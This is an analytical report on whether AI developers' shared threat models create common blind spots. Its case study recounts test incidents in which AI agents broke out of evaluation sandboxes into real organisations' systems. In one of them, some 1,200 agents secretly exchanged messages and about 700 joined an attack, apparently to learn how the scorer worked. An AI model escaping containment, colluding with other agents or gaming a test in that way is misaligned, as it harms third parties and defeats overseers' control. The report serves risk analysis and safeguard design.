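Supporters of a common threat model can reply that a requirement can't crowd out analysis that a company wasn't doing. In banking, the stress tests made companies examine a danger they had neglected. Many large banks didn't have enough capital to absorb their losses in 2008, as Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, points out. *Stress testing convergence* (2016), an article co-written by consultants at Oliver Wyman, calls such testing probably the most significant change since the crisis in how regulators and banks look at risk management. Large banks already had sophisticated models in 2008, so even a company with plenty of analysts may need someone to make it ask a particular question.

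The reply is strongest for companies that do little threat modelling. Suppose there are 20 harm pathways and a standard lists 12 of them. A company with no threat modellers would have found none, so it gains 12. Any company that would have found fewer than 12 on its own ends up with a longer list by using the standard, even if it then stops looking for others.

The calculation is different for a company with a strong team. Suppose the team finds each pathway with probability 0.7, so it would find 14 of the 20 on average. If it adopts the standard and keeps searching just as hard, it will have the 12 listed pathways and 70 per cent of the other eight, or 17.6. If the standard halves the team's chance of finding each unlisted pathway, it will still have 14.8, slightly more than the 14 it would find alone.

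Suppose five strong teams make the same choice. Without the standard, all five miss a given pathway with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024, if their omissions are independent. If the standard halves each team's chance of finding an unlisted pathway, all five miss it with probability 0.65⁵, or 0.12, about 48 times as high. On average, all five teams would then miss nearly one of the eight unlisted pathways, whereas without the standard they would almost certainly have found all 20 between them. Each company's list would be longer than it would have been without the standard, so none would see a problem. Real teams' omissions overlap, which would make the difference smaller, but the companies with the best analysts would still have the most to lose.

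The reply therefore suits a small company releasing its first powerful model, or one like Cohere, whose framework is narrow. It is less convincing for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already write their own threat models. Laws tend to cover companies like these three. A standard imposed through the Illinois audit law, for instance, would apply only to developers with large revenues, which can mostly afford their own analysts.

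Nobody outside the AI developers knows how much original analysis a required model could crowd out, because their published frameworks reveal little about how they look for new dangers. A requirement can also make even a large developer cover more risks, as it did when OpenAI brought manipulation back into its newer framework.

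## Have AI developers already missed the same harm together?

The clearest sign that AI developers share blind spots would be a harm that several of them failed to foresee. The best candidate is a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents being tested got into the computer systems of real organisations. Another possible case is the assumption in biological threat models that people without laboratory experience will fail to make a weapon even with good advice from an AI system. Nobody has shown that this assumption is wrong or that it has led to harm, but if it is wrong, several developers have made the same mistake.

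### Tests that reached real organisations

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a simulated network and asking it to find information hidden there. They usually switch off some of the safeguards that customers get, because they want to know what the model itself can do. Such a test is safe only if the model can't damage anything real. In 2026 that condition failed in tests run by three organisations:

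| Who ran the tests | Whose models | Did the testers intend internet access? | Causes named afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's | No | Models that cheated and broke out of isolation; missing safeguards |
| Irregular, a security start-up | Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's | No | Internet access left on by mistake; a fictional company that shared its name with a real website |
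| The UK's AI Security Institute | OpenAI's and one other developer's | Yes | Unclear instructions about how agents could use the internet |

In the largest incident, in July, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

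OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to the models' misaligned behaviour and the company's failure to protect internal tests as well as it protects its products. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used AI tools to read most of the records, and did not examine the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. The explanation of why the defences failed therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

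Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic started searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude got into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. Irregular had built the tests used in all six.

OpenAI, Meta and Google also later disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the break-ins to one test scenario involving a fictional company. The start-up's engineers had checked whether the company's name was already in use, but missed a little-known website that used it.

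The British case differed because the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute's monitoring caught the activity three days after the test began.

### Did any framework warn about testing?

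Judging by their published risk domains, actors and thresholds, none of the four companies' safety frameworks treated a capability test as a possible source of harm. OpenAI's probably comes closest, since its highest tier requires safeguards during development as well as at release. The cyber sections mostly cover people who use a model to attack someone, and the loss-of-control sections mostly cover models that resist oversight.

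The break-ins during Irregular's tests fit neither description. Nobody was using the models to commit a crime, and Anthropic saw no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told reporters it didn't regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment. The break-ins would count as mistakes in Shah and colleagues' classification, and Google DeepMind's account of its approach leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering. So the gap at Google was partly a deliberate choice about scope.

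The choice is defensible, because safety frameworks are about catastrophes. The most serious break-in Anthropic found exposed several hundred rows of a database, far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the models under test are often the newest and have the fewest safeguards. If a test can't contain them, the same weakness could matter far more as models become more capable.

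The companies' accounts suggest that they underestimated the danger. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and that it needs "to change how we model such threats". In its technical report, OpenAI says it designed its controls around its "understanding of the threat at the time". It had planned for unauthorised network traffic, but not for agents that combined several unknown weaknesses and shared what they learned.

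The technical report also advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. A similar assumption underlies frameworks that describe attackers as novices, experts or state programmes, and the public catalogue of human attackers' techniques that risk modellers use.

Still, the companies had some warning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents running inside a company without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them hard to shut down. The July incident at OpenAI closely resembled this danger, although METR was mainly concerned with agents that companies put to work, not agents under test.

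OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't grasp the significance of this. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that, by its own later estimate, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It used that kind of monitoring on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI failed partly because it didn't connect the information and tools it already had, so a better list of pathways might not have helped.

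Anthropic's position is harder to judge because it puts its threat models in its Risk Reports instead of its framework. Any of the four may also have considered the danger in private documents.

### One supplier, one assumption or similar models?

All four companies had break-ins during tests they bought from the same start-up, Irregular. That shared supplier is the best explanation for the break-ins, though the overlap wasn't visible in the companies' frameworks.

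In the scenario at issue, a malicious employee uses an AI model to reach a company's confidential data. Irregular included it because both its customers and its own threat modellers considered it an important risk. The developers were therefore already using a common reference scenario, although no standard required one. A single name clash that Irregular missed affected several customers at once.

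The accounts don't match completely. Irregular attributes all its customers' disclosures to one issue in one scenario, whereas Anthropic says its three incidents occurred in three different scenarios. Unintended internet access was common to all three incidents, so it explains more of them than the clash of names does.

Anthropic calls the fault a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, while OpenAI calls it a misconfiguration. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that it wasn't a "sandbox escape", meaning that the models hadn't broken out of a sealed environment. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers. A standard form recording whether internet access was on might have prevented the misunderstanding without anybody having to share a threat model.

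The supplier, Irregular, can't explain every incident, because it wasn't involved in OpenAI's or the British one. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts Meta's and Anthropic's incidents, which resulted from configuration errors, with OpenAI's, in which the models found their own way out.

A shared assumption could link all three places, because everyone involved trusted the boundary around the test more than they should have. It would also help explain why the problem in Irregular's tests lasted from April to late July. Anthropic says it and Irregular could have checked for internet access before the tests, watched the logs in real time and read the transcripts more thoroughly.

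However, careful people could also have missed the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of them. Irregular also says that the trouble usually began late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and that monitoring software has difficulty distinguishing forbidden attacks from the simulated ones the test asks for. The long delay is therefore weak evidence that the companies all took containment for granted.

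Similar model capabilities may matter as much as similar beliefs among developers. Irregular argues that the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could get into it, so the incident is little evidence about any one of them. If several companies' models reach this level of skill within months of each other, their tests will become dangerous at about the same time, whatever their threat models contain.

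One comparison suggests that the supplier mattered more than the models' capability. METR (2026), which also tests leading models, reported no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations. But that report followed only an initial scan, and METR's tests may give models less reason to attack anything.

The evidence suggests that four companies had nearly the same accident mainly because they shared a supplier. The assumption that tests were contained probably made the accidents last longer, and the models' growing skill made them possible. The companies had written their own threat models, so the accidents did not require a common one.

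The affair also shows how fast one discovery can lead to others. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic found its own three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI models had been involved in a separate incident, which OpenAI hadn't known about.

The public learned of the incidents later than the developers did. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts Irregular's warning to all four developers in late July with their separate announcements. Google confirmed its incidents only in September, after a newspaper report. Engadget reports that Google hadn't thought them worth disclosing because they caused no harm.

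### Does a lack of laboratory skill still stop novices?

The biological case concerns a judgement that developers made knowingly. Many analysts have long argued that a novice with perfect instructions would still fail in the laboratory, because experiments depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and can't easily put into words. If so, a chatbot that knows a great deal of biology adds much less to the danger from amateurs than its test scores suggest. But every developer that relies on this assumption underestimates the same danger if it is wrong.

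Brent and McKelvey (2025), writing for the research organisation RAND, argued that the assumption was wrong and that safety assessments therefore understated the risk. They pointed to people without formal training who had taught themselves difficult technical work. They also argued that experts can write down much of the supposedly tacit knowledge, and that a language model can then pass it on. They thought existing tests paid too little attention to how AI helps people who already have some skill. Their evidence was historical cases and models' written answers, so it couldn't show how much a novice would achieve with an AI system.

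Hong and colleagues tested that directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. This appears to support the developers' assumption. The large gains in the March 2026 trial that Zhang describes came on tasks that novices could do at a computer, so knowing how to do laboratory work still seemed to be different from being able to do it.

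The trial can't support much more than that. The percentages correspond to four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 with only the internet, so a single participant accounts for most of the difference. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with a true gain from AI of six or seven percentage points, which would roughly double the success rate. Hong and colleagues also saw signs that the AI group got further on individual tasks, and they described the overall effect as a modest benefit. The five successes without AI fit Brent and McKelvey's point that inexperience isn't an absolute barrier.

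The trial's greatest limitation is that it used models from mid-2025. Developers had already released newer ones by the time the results appeared, and the models of late 2026 are more capable than those. The trial is good evidence of what novices could do with the models available that summer. A developer that cites it to play down the risk from a current model has to assume that laboratory skill doesn't become easier to teach as models improve, which is the point in dispute. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some laboratory training, or about a small group that keeps trying for longer than the study lasted.

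Developers probably shared the assumption, since nearly all of them imagine a similar novice in their biological threat models. It most likely came from their reliance on the same research on past weapons programmes and the few specialists who know that research. But developers knew about the question, so this was not an omission. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, without waiting for proof that their models could guide a novice through the work.

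A more immediate risk is that every developer now adopts the trial's result as its own estimate of uplift. They would then all rely on a number that depends on nine successful participants and outdated models. Only repeating the trial with current models would show how far off that number is.

### Why these cases are weak evidence

People outside the companies usually learn about a shared omission only if it causes harm or somebody looks for it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. If OpenAI's agents had not attacked a company that detected them, Anthropic might never have searched, and Irregular's customers might still believe that their tests were sealed. Even a thorough search can miss incidents. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions a fourth Anthropic incident, which the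 company reported after the first three. The known cases could be most of the shared omissions or a tiny fraction of them.

Omissions are easiest to see when developers' frameworks differ. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and Google DeepMind added it, anyone could compare the two frameworks and ask which company was right. If all the frameworks leave out the same danger, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

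The timing of disclosures can also make separate failures look more closely connected than they are. The incidents in Irregular's tests and at OpenAI date from April to July, but most of the disclosures came within about two weeks of each other because one company's announcement prompted others to search.

One case of developers missing the same harm also doesn't show why they missed it. They might share a threat model or a supplier, or they might have worked separately on a danger that is hard for anyone to foresee, as in Eckhardt and Lee's calculations. To measure how much developers' omissions overlap, researchers would also need to know how often one developer missed a danger that the others caught, and those cases rarely make the news. Researchers could measure overlap in the hospital studies because they had both teams' complete lists, including the failures that only one team had found.

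The 2026 incidents allow a better test. An investigator could ask Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the internal threat models they were using in June 2026 and check which ones mentioned harm during testing. If one company had listed the danger and the others hadn't, that would support the case for separate analysis. If none had, the investigator could look for a common source, such as the same consultants or an earlier framework they all copied. The documents would have to predate the first disclosure, because every developer's list will include the danger now.

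## How can developers share threat models and still search for harms independently?

Developers could share some parts of a threat model and write the rest alone, or they could work alone first and share afterwards. There are at least six such approaches, most with a precedent in another field, and developers could combine several.

### Share some layers and leave others free

The simplest arrangement is to decide layer by layer. Each of the five layers of a threat model has something to gain and something to lose from being common:

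| Layer | What developers gain by sharing it | What they risk by sharing it | What they risk by keeping their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Readers know whether two "novices" have the same skills | Harms that don't fit the terms become hard to describe | Disagreements hide behind different words |
| Documentation template | Missing baselines and skipped steps become visible | Teams stop thinking once every heading is full | Reviewers have to decode every report separately |
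| Reference scenarios | Overseers can compare results for the same gang | Everyone studies clerks and nobody studies the invoice agent | Two results may describe different attackers |
| Numerical assumptions | The same test result leads to the same decision | One wrong figure pushes every decision the same way | Companies with equally risky systems reach opposite decisions |
| Tests with thresholds | Overseers can rank systems against one pass mark | Developers tune their systems to one test, flaws included | Each developer can write itself an easy test |

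Sharing the lower three layers carries the greatest risk of shared blind spots, because those layers determine which attackers and steps a developer examines. Sharing the upper layers can still make results much more comparable. In the European Banking Authority's exercises, clearer instructions for recording one type of contract made banks' figures much more alike, even though each bank kept its own model.

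However, even a shared vocabulary can narrow a search. Zhang's scheme describes the actor behind a harm, but an invoice-paying agent can send money to the wrong account by mistake, with no criminal involved. A team that starts with the actor may never consider that kind of harm.

Developers could also share a method of searching for harms instead of a list of scenarios. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and co-authors in which analysts go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on and which parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. An analyst who asked what an incompetent system could do with access to a company's payments would probably think of the invoice agent. Teams using this method would still tend to miss any harms it doesn't lead them to consider.

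### Require a common minimum and judge the rest separately

A regulator could require every developer to analyse a short list of scenarios and then submit its own analysis of dangers that the list omits. The EU Code similarly names four risks that every signatory must assess. In the payments case, each developer would run the test with the simulated clerk and report which other frauds it had considered.

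Touzet and colleagues surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the wider range of risks. For AI, they sketch a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits they have set in advance. Some participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues wanted a similar division of work, with developers producing at least a baseline risk model and outsiders using their own information to challenge or extend it. They added that no organisation should both help a developer build a model and later audit it.

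An auditor can easily judge the common part, but has no set standard for judging the developer's own analysis. Counting pathways would be a poor one. Software inspectors read a document to find its defects. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) warn that if an inspection is treated as inadequate when it finds too few defects, inspectors may be tempted to find just enough to pass. Likewise, a developer required to list five original pathways would list five, whether or not anyone had looked hard for them.

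The auditor could instead ask who did the search, how long they spent, and which pathways they considered and rejected. It could also keep a private list of pathways that the common minimum omits. If the list has eight fraud pathways, a developer whose own analysis includes six of them has probably searched well, and one that found only one probably hasn't. If every developer missed the same two, those should go into the next version of the minimum.

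The developer's own analysis could still become a formality, since the shared part is easier to check. The two parts need separate verdicts so that an excellent result with the simulated clerk can't make up for a thin search for other harms.

### Search separately, then pool

Pooling leaves the sharing until the end. With five independent teams, it reduced the chance that any developer's list omits the invoice agent from 0.67 to 0.00032. To get anywhere near that, developers would have to keep the searches apart until they were finished:

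1. The developers agree on the scope, the vocabulary and what counts as one pathway, but exchange no examples.
2. Each team searches alone for a fixed period, such as four weeks. Some teams start from catastrophes and others from an AI system's abilities, and at least one team comes from outside the industry.
3. Each team gives its dated list to a neutral body before seeing anybody else's.
4. The neutral body matches the lists and records which teams found each pathway.
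5. Any pathway that one team found goes on the common list. A developer that rejects a pathway must explain why in writing.
6. The neutral body estimates how many pathways every team missed, and asks for another search if the number is high.

Existing schemes cover parts of this. The members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange some safety information, and the Forum hopes to include other AI companies and perhaps governments. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would pass reports of AI flaws to subscribers, because a flaw in one model may also exist in others. A company might subscribe to reports about its own models, and a government agency to those about cybersecurity. The workshop's participants cited NASA's aviation reporting system as a neutral channel for companies that hesitated to share information directly with regulators. But all these schemes mainly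 deal with problems that somebody has already found, and none requires its members to search separately first.

### Estimating what every team missed

For the last step, the neutral body could use the animal-counting method that researchers applied to the London blood-thinning service. Software engineers have used it on inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections after 10 Years Research*. Suppose one team lists 20 pathways, another lists 25, and 10 appear on both lists:

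| | Second team found it | Second team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First team found it | 10 | 10 |
| First team missed it | 15 | ? |

The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 pathways, or half. If the teams searched independently and every pathway was equally easy to find, the second team should also have found about half of all the pathways that exist. Its 25 pathways are then half of the total, which must be about 50:

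20 × 25 ÷ 10 = 50.

Together, the teams have found 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 of an estimated 50 pathways, which leaves about 15 that neither has found. The method in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the same answer by filling in the empty cell of the table with 10 × 15 ÷ 10 = 15.

With counts this small, the estimate is rough. El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six versions of the method in simulated inspections and recommended Chapman's, which corrects for small samples. It gives 21 × 26 ÷ 11 − 1, or about 49 pathways. By a standard formula, the margin of error is about 15 pathways either way, which is as large as the estimated number of missed pathways.

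Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If another 20 pathways were invisible to both teams, their lists would be the same, and the formula would still give 50 when the true total was 70. Milder differences in difficulty also lower the estimate. Suppose there are 100 pathways, each team misses 5 per cent of the easy half and 35 per cent of the hard half, and the teams work separately. Each finds 80 on average, and about 66 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 97. By that estimate, both teams missed about three pathways, when they actually missed about six.

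Briand and colleagues checked such estimates against real inspections of documents whose defects they already knew. The estimates were generally too low, and they recommend a version of the method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. With fewer than four inspectors, though, no version was accurate enough to be useful, and even the best one for three inspectors was typically 27 per cent too low. By that standard, two threat modelling teams are too few, and developers should probably have at least four.

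A common starting list distorts the estimate more. Suppose 50 pathways exist and both teams start with the same standard list of 10. Of the other 40, the first team finds 16 and the second finds 20, with 8 in common. Including the standard list, they have 26 and 30 pathways, with 18 in common. Together they have found 38, so 12 are missing. The formula now gives a total of 26 × 30 ÷ 18, or about 43, which implies that only about five are missing. If both teams returned only the standard list, the formula would give 10 × 10 ÷ 10 = 10, which implies that none are missing.

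The neutral body could partly correct for this by counting only the pathways that weren't on the standard list. In this example, that gives 16 × 20 ÷ 8 = 40, which is correct. But the correction works only if the list didn't influence how the teams searched for other pathways, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that it would.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the neutral body fails to notice that two differently worded entries describe the same pathway, it will undercount the overlap. With 8 matches instead of 10, the estimated total rises from 50 to about 63. Far-fetched pathways that only one team would think of also raise the estimate, because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap.

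The estimate is therefore more useful as a reason to keep searching than as a reason to stop. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, using Chapman's version to decide whether to reinspect a document led to better decisions than the usual practice in software companies, which was never to reinspect. If their lists barely overlap, developers should look again. If the lists overlap almost completely, either the search was thorough or the teams think alike, and developers can't tell which from the formula.

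### Keep several models and compare them

Pooling gives developers one list of pathways, but they also need to estimate how much harm each pathway could cause. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at their workshop that the field should expect to need several risk models, and that this is a strength. One reason is that different decisions require different models. To decide whether a system has crossed a threshold, a developer needs a model that defines the boundary clearly and errs on the side of caution. To choose between safeguards, it needs a model that shows which step each safeguard blocks, and rough estimates may be enough.

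The other reason is that comparing models shows which assumptions matter. Suppose one team multiplies the chances of each step in the payments fraud as if they were independent, while another assumes that some companies are careless at every step. The first estimates that the AI system adds $500,000 a year to losses, and the second $820,000. Both also estimate the effect of two safeguards:

| | Steps independent | Some companies careless throughout |
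|---|---|---|
| Losses added by the system | $500,000 | $820,000 |
| Saved by cutting attempts from 600 to 400 | $200,000 | $328,000 |
| Saved by making messages a quarter less convincing | $150,000 | $246,000 |

If the developer has promised to act at $600,000, the models give different answers about whether it must. But in each model, limiting the number of attempts saves more than weakening the messages. The workshop's participants thought this kind of agreement might matter more for decisions than accurate absolute figures. The difference between the models is also useful, because it shows that the developer should find out how companies' mistakes cluster before it spends money on anything else.

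Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted better in the past, and Jackson and colleagues suggest something similar for AI risk. Nobody can yet calculate such weights for AI catastrophes because no model has a record of predicting them, so developers would have to weight the models equally or rely on judgement. Agreement between models also means little if the teams took their figures from the same experts, as with the correlated panels. Models with different structures can also be laborious to compare. Of the two proposals that Jackson and colleagues review, one follows an attack step by step, while the other uses a network of variables, including defences, to determine whether a cyber threat crosses a threshold.

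Somebody also has to turn several results into advice. Participants found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change an appealing example because it summarises models built by separate groups in one assessment. They also discussed its faults: it is open to political pressure, and it has historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of the models' projections. A similar body for AI could lose the most worrying results in the same way. One precaution would be to publish every model's result beside the summary, so that outsiders could see what the consensus had left out. Participants had no easy answer to the underlying problem, which is that broad participation makes such a body more legitimate but also gives companies and governments more chances to apply pressure.

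### Assume that the shared model is wrong

Several models can still miss the same thing. Nuclear regulators deal with this by assuming the failure has happened and asking what else would prevent harm.

A reactor has several copies of its protection system so that one can take over if another breaks. If they all run the same software, one hidden defect can disable them together. Testing can't rule this out, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), because all but fairly simple digital systems have too many ways to fail for anyone to know them all or test them fully. The guidance also says that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely such failures are, though engineers can still work out what would happen if one occurred. Identical requirements, such as a shared threat model, can make supposedly separate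 systems vulnerable to the same failure even if their software is written separately.

The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires a company that wants to install such a system to:

1. identify where a common software failure could strike and how the plant would cope;
2. analyse the effects of each assumed failure;
3. show that it can prevent the failure, limit its effects or demonstrate that the risk is small, and otherwise provide a different means of protection;
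4. give operators displays and manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to disable.

The different means does not have to perform the same function as the original, and a person can operate it if there is time. But the company must explain in writing why the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

Five developers that shared a threat model could ask the same question. They wouldn't know that their model omits the invoice agent, but they could assume that money will leave a company by some route that they haven't listed. Then they could check which safeguards would still work:

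| Safeguard | Does it rely on the clerk scenario? | Would it limit losses from the invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system refuses to write to payments clerks | Yes | No |
| Monitoring looks for messages in a supplier's name | Yes | No |
| No AI agent can pay more than a fixed sum without a person's approval | No | Yes, above that sum |
| Companies can report losses to a hotline | No | Yes, after the first loss |

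One omission defeats both of the first two safeguards, even though they look like separate layers of protection. The question would also have been useful before the break-ins of 2026, because a developer that assumed its test could reach the internet would have wanted to monitor it live. OpenAI had live monitoring but wasn't using it there.

This arrangement is harder to apply to AI than to reactors. Reactor designers know what a backup must achieve, because a few functions, such as stopping the reaction and cooling the core, protect the public in almost any accident. AI developers have no agreed list of such functions. Some safeguards also disappear if a company publishes a model's weights, since it can no longer monitor or withdraw the model. Backups can also do harm. The NRC worries about safety systems that start when they aren't needed, and users would soon object to a payment limit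 that blocked thousands of legitimate invoices.

Companies also press for exceptions. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), the NRC's senior manager, asked its commissioners to let companies use risk estimates to justify having no different automatic backup. The commissioners approved the change, with edits, in 2023. Spending less on small risks makes sense, and the NRC expects a more rigorous analysis for a system that shuts down the reactor than for the control room's air conditioning. But an AI developer that wanted to prove that an omission from its threat model was unimportant would need to estimate the omission's effects, and it would probably use the same threat model to do so.

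There is also no reliable measure of how different a backup must be. The NRC cites a method for scoring diversity, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that companies shouldn't rely on it alone, so AI developers would have to argue each case in words.

### Give the model an expiry date

Even a shared model that was right when developers adopted it will become outdated. After a version's expiry date, a pass under it would no longer count. The workshop's participants didn't agree on how often developers should revise risk models, but they generally wanted changes in the evidence, not just the calendar, to trigger revisions. On a fixed schedule, developers may revise too rarely when AI is changing fast and waste effort when little has changed. The triggers they suggested included a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, a surprising test result or the failure of a core assumption.

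For this to work, developers need a written record of what they have assumed. Jackson and colleagues propose listing each assumption with its evidence and the team's confidence in it. The payments model might have these entries:

| Assumption | Evidence | What would force a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs make 200 attempts a year without AI | Police and bank reports | Reports rise by half within six months |
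| AI is no help with telephone fraud | One trial with a poor synthetic voice | A developer releases a much better voice |
| A person approves every payment | Survey of companies | More than 5 per cent of companies let AI agents pay invoices |

The third entry would eventually have led the developers to the invoice agent, although none of them had listed it. But somebody had to notice that the threat model assumed human approval, and people rarely write down assumptions that seem obvious.

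Expiry dates also tempt maintainers to extend an old threat model when the new version isn't ready. The NRC took 21 months to turn Dorman's August 2022 request into revised staff guidance, and that was one change by one regulator. It is now revising its regulations as a whole, as the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains. For AI, a safer rule would require each developer to defend its own analysis from the time a model expires until a new version appears.

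Frequent revisions make it harder to compare results over time. If a system scores 55 per cent with the old simulated clerk and its successor scores 65 per cent with a new clerk, the difference may come from the clerk. Developers could run one system through both versions whenever the test changes, which would require an extra test run but keep the results comparable.

### Secrecy, lawsuits and competition law

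Pooling and comparison require developers to reveal things they normally keep secret, and a body that held every developer's list would attract thieves. Jackson and colleagues favour disclosure in tiers, with the detail each recipient sees depending on their security clearance or legal role. The neutral body may be able to tell that two teams have found the same pathway from the actor, the weak point and the type of harm, without knowing the method. But vaguer descriptions would cause more matching errors and make the overlap estimate less reliable in the fields where developers most need it.

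Companies may also fear that a shared pathway will be used against them in court, especially if they have no safeguard against it yet. The workshop's participants suggested a safe harbour, or legal protection for those who disclose a risk in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum adds that joining a sharing scheme shouldn't by itself trigger a duty to report to regulators, or companies will limit what they share. The legal protection needs a time limit, because otherwise a company could report a danger, do nothing about it and be better protected than one that had never looked.

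Competition law restricts what rival companies may agree on. Exchanging pathways would fit fairly well with the narrow sharing that the Forum's members have already arranged. Agreeing on common thresholds would be legally more delicate, because it could determine when companies delay their products. A regulator or standards body could set the thresholds instead, after consulting the developers.

### Who pays for the search?

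A developer that will receive everyone else's findings has little reason to search for harms itself. If four developers each have an independent 0.2 chance of missing the invoice agent, the chance that their pooled list omits it is 0.0016. A fifth search would reduce that to 0.00032, and the fifth developer may not think the reduction is worth weeks of expert time. If all five reason this way, nobody searches and there are no findings to share.

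Requiring each team to submit its list before seeing the others' removes the easiest way to free ride, but a developer can still submit a list it put little effort into. The neutral body could discourage this by using its records of which teams regularly find pathways that others miss. It could publish those results or let developers with strong records contribute less money. Rewards would have to depend on findings that reviewers considered plausible, or teams would pad their lists with absurd ones.

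Small developers may not be able to afford their own search. They could use the common list and lend an expert to a joint team, since the pool can work without a separate search by every company. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite an experiment on computer code in which two inspectors did about as well as four, and both did better than one. Threat models may need more searchers than code, because inspectors can check code against a specification but have no earlier document to check a threat model against. El-Emam and Laitenberger note that other documents with this problem, such as the original requirements for a piece of software, often get more inspectors.

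### Choosing the mildest model

A developer that can choose among several approved models has a reason to pick the one that gives the lowest risk estimate. Suppose five approved models estimate that a system adds $300,000, $450,000, $500,000, $600,000 and $820,000 a year to fraud losses, and the developer has promised to act if the estimate reaches $400,000. Only the first model would let it avoid acting. After a few releases, every developer might be using that model, and the industry would end up with a common model chosen for its low estimates.

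A floor like the one in banking would limit the damage, and so would requiring developers to name their model before they see any results. But a developer could still guess which model would be most favorable to its system. It would be better to require results from all five models and fix in advance how to combine them. Taking the highest figure would be cautious but would let the most pessimistic team decide every case. The middle figure, $500,000, is harder to manipulate. One model is already below $400,000, so a company would have to influence two of the other four to bring the middle figure below that threshold. This protection depends on the teams being separate. If two of those four teams relied on the same adviser, influencing that one person might be enough.
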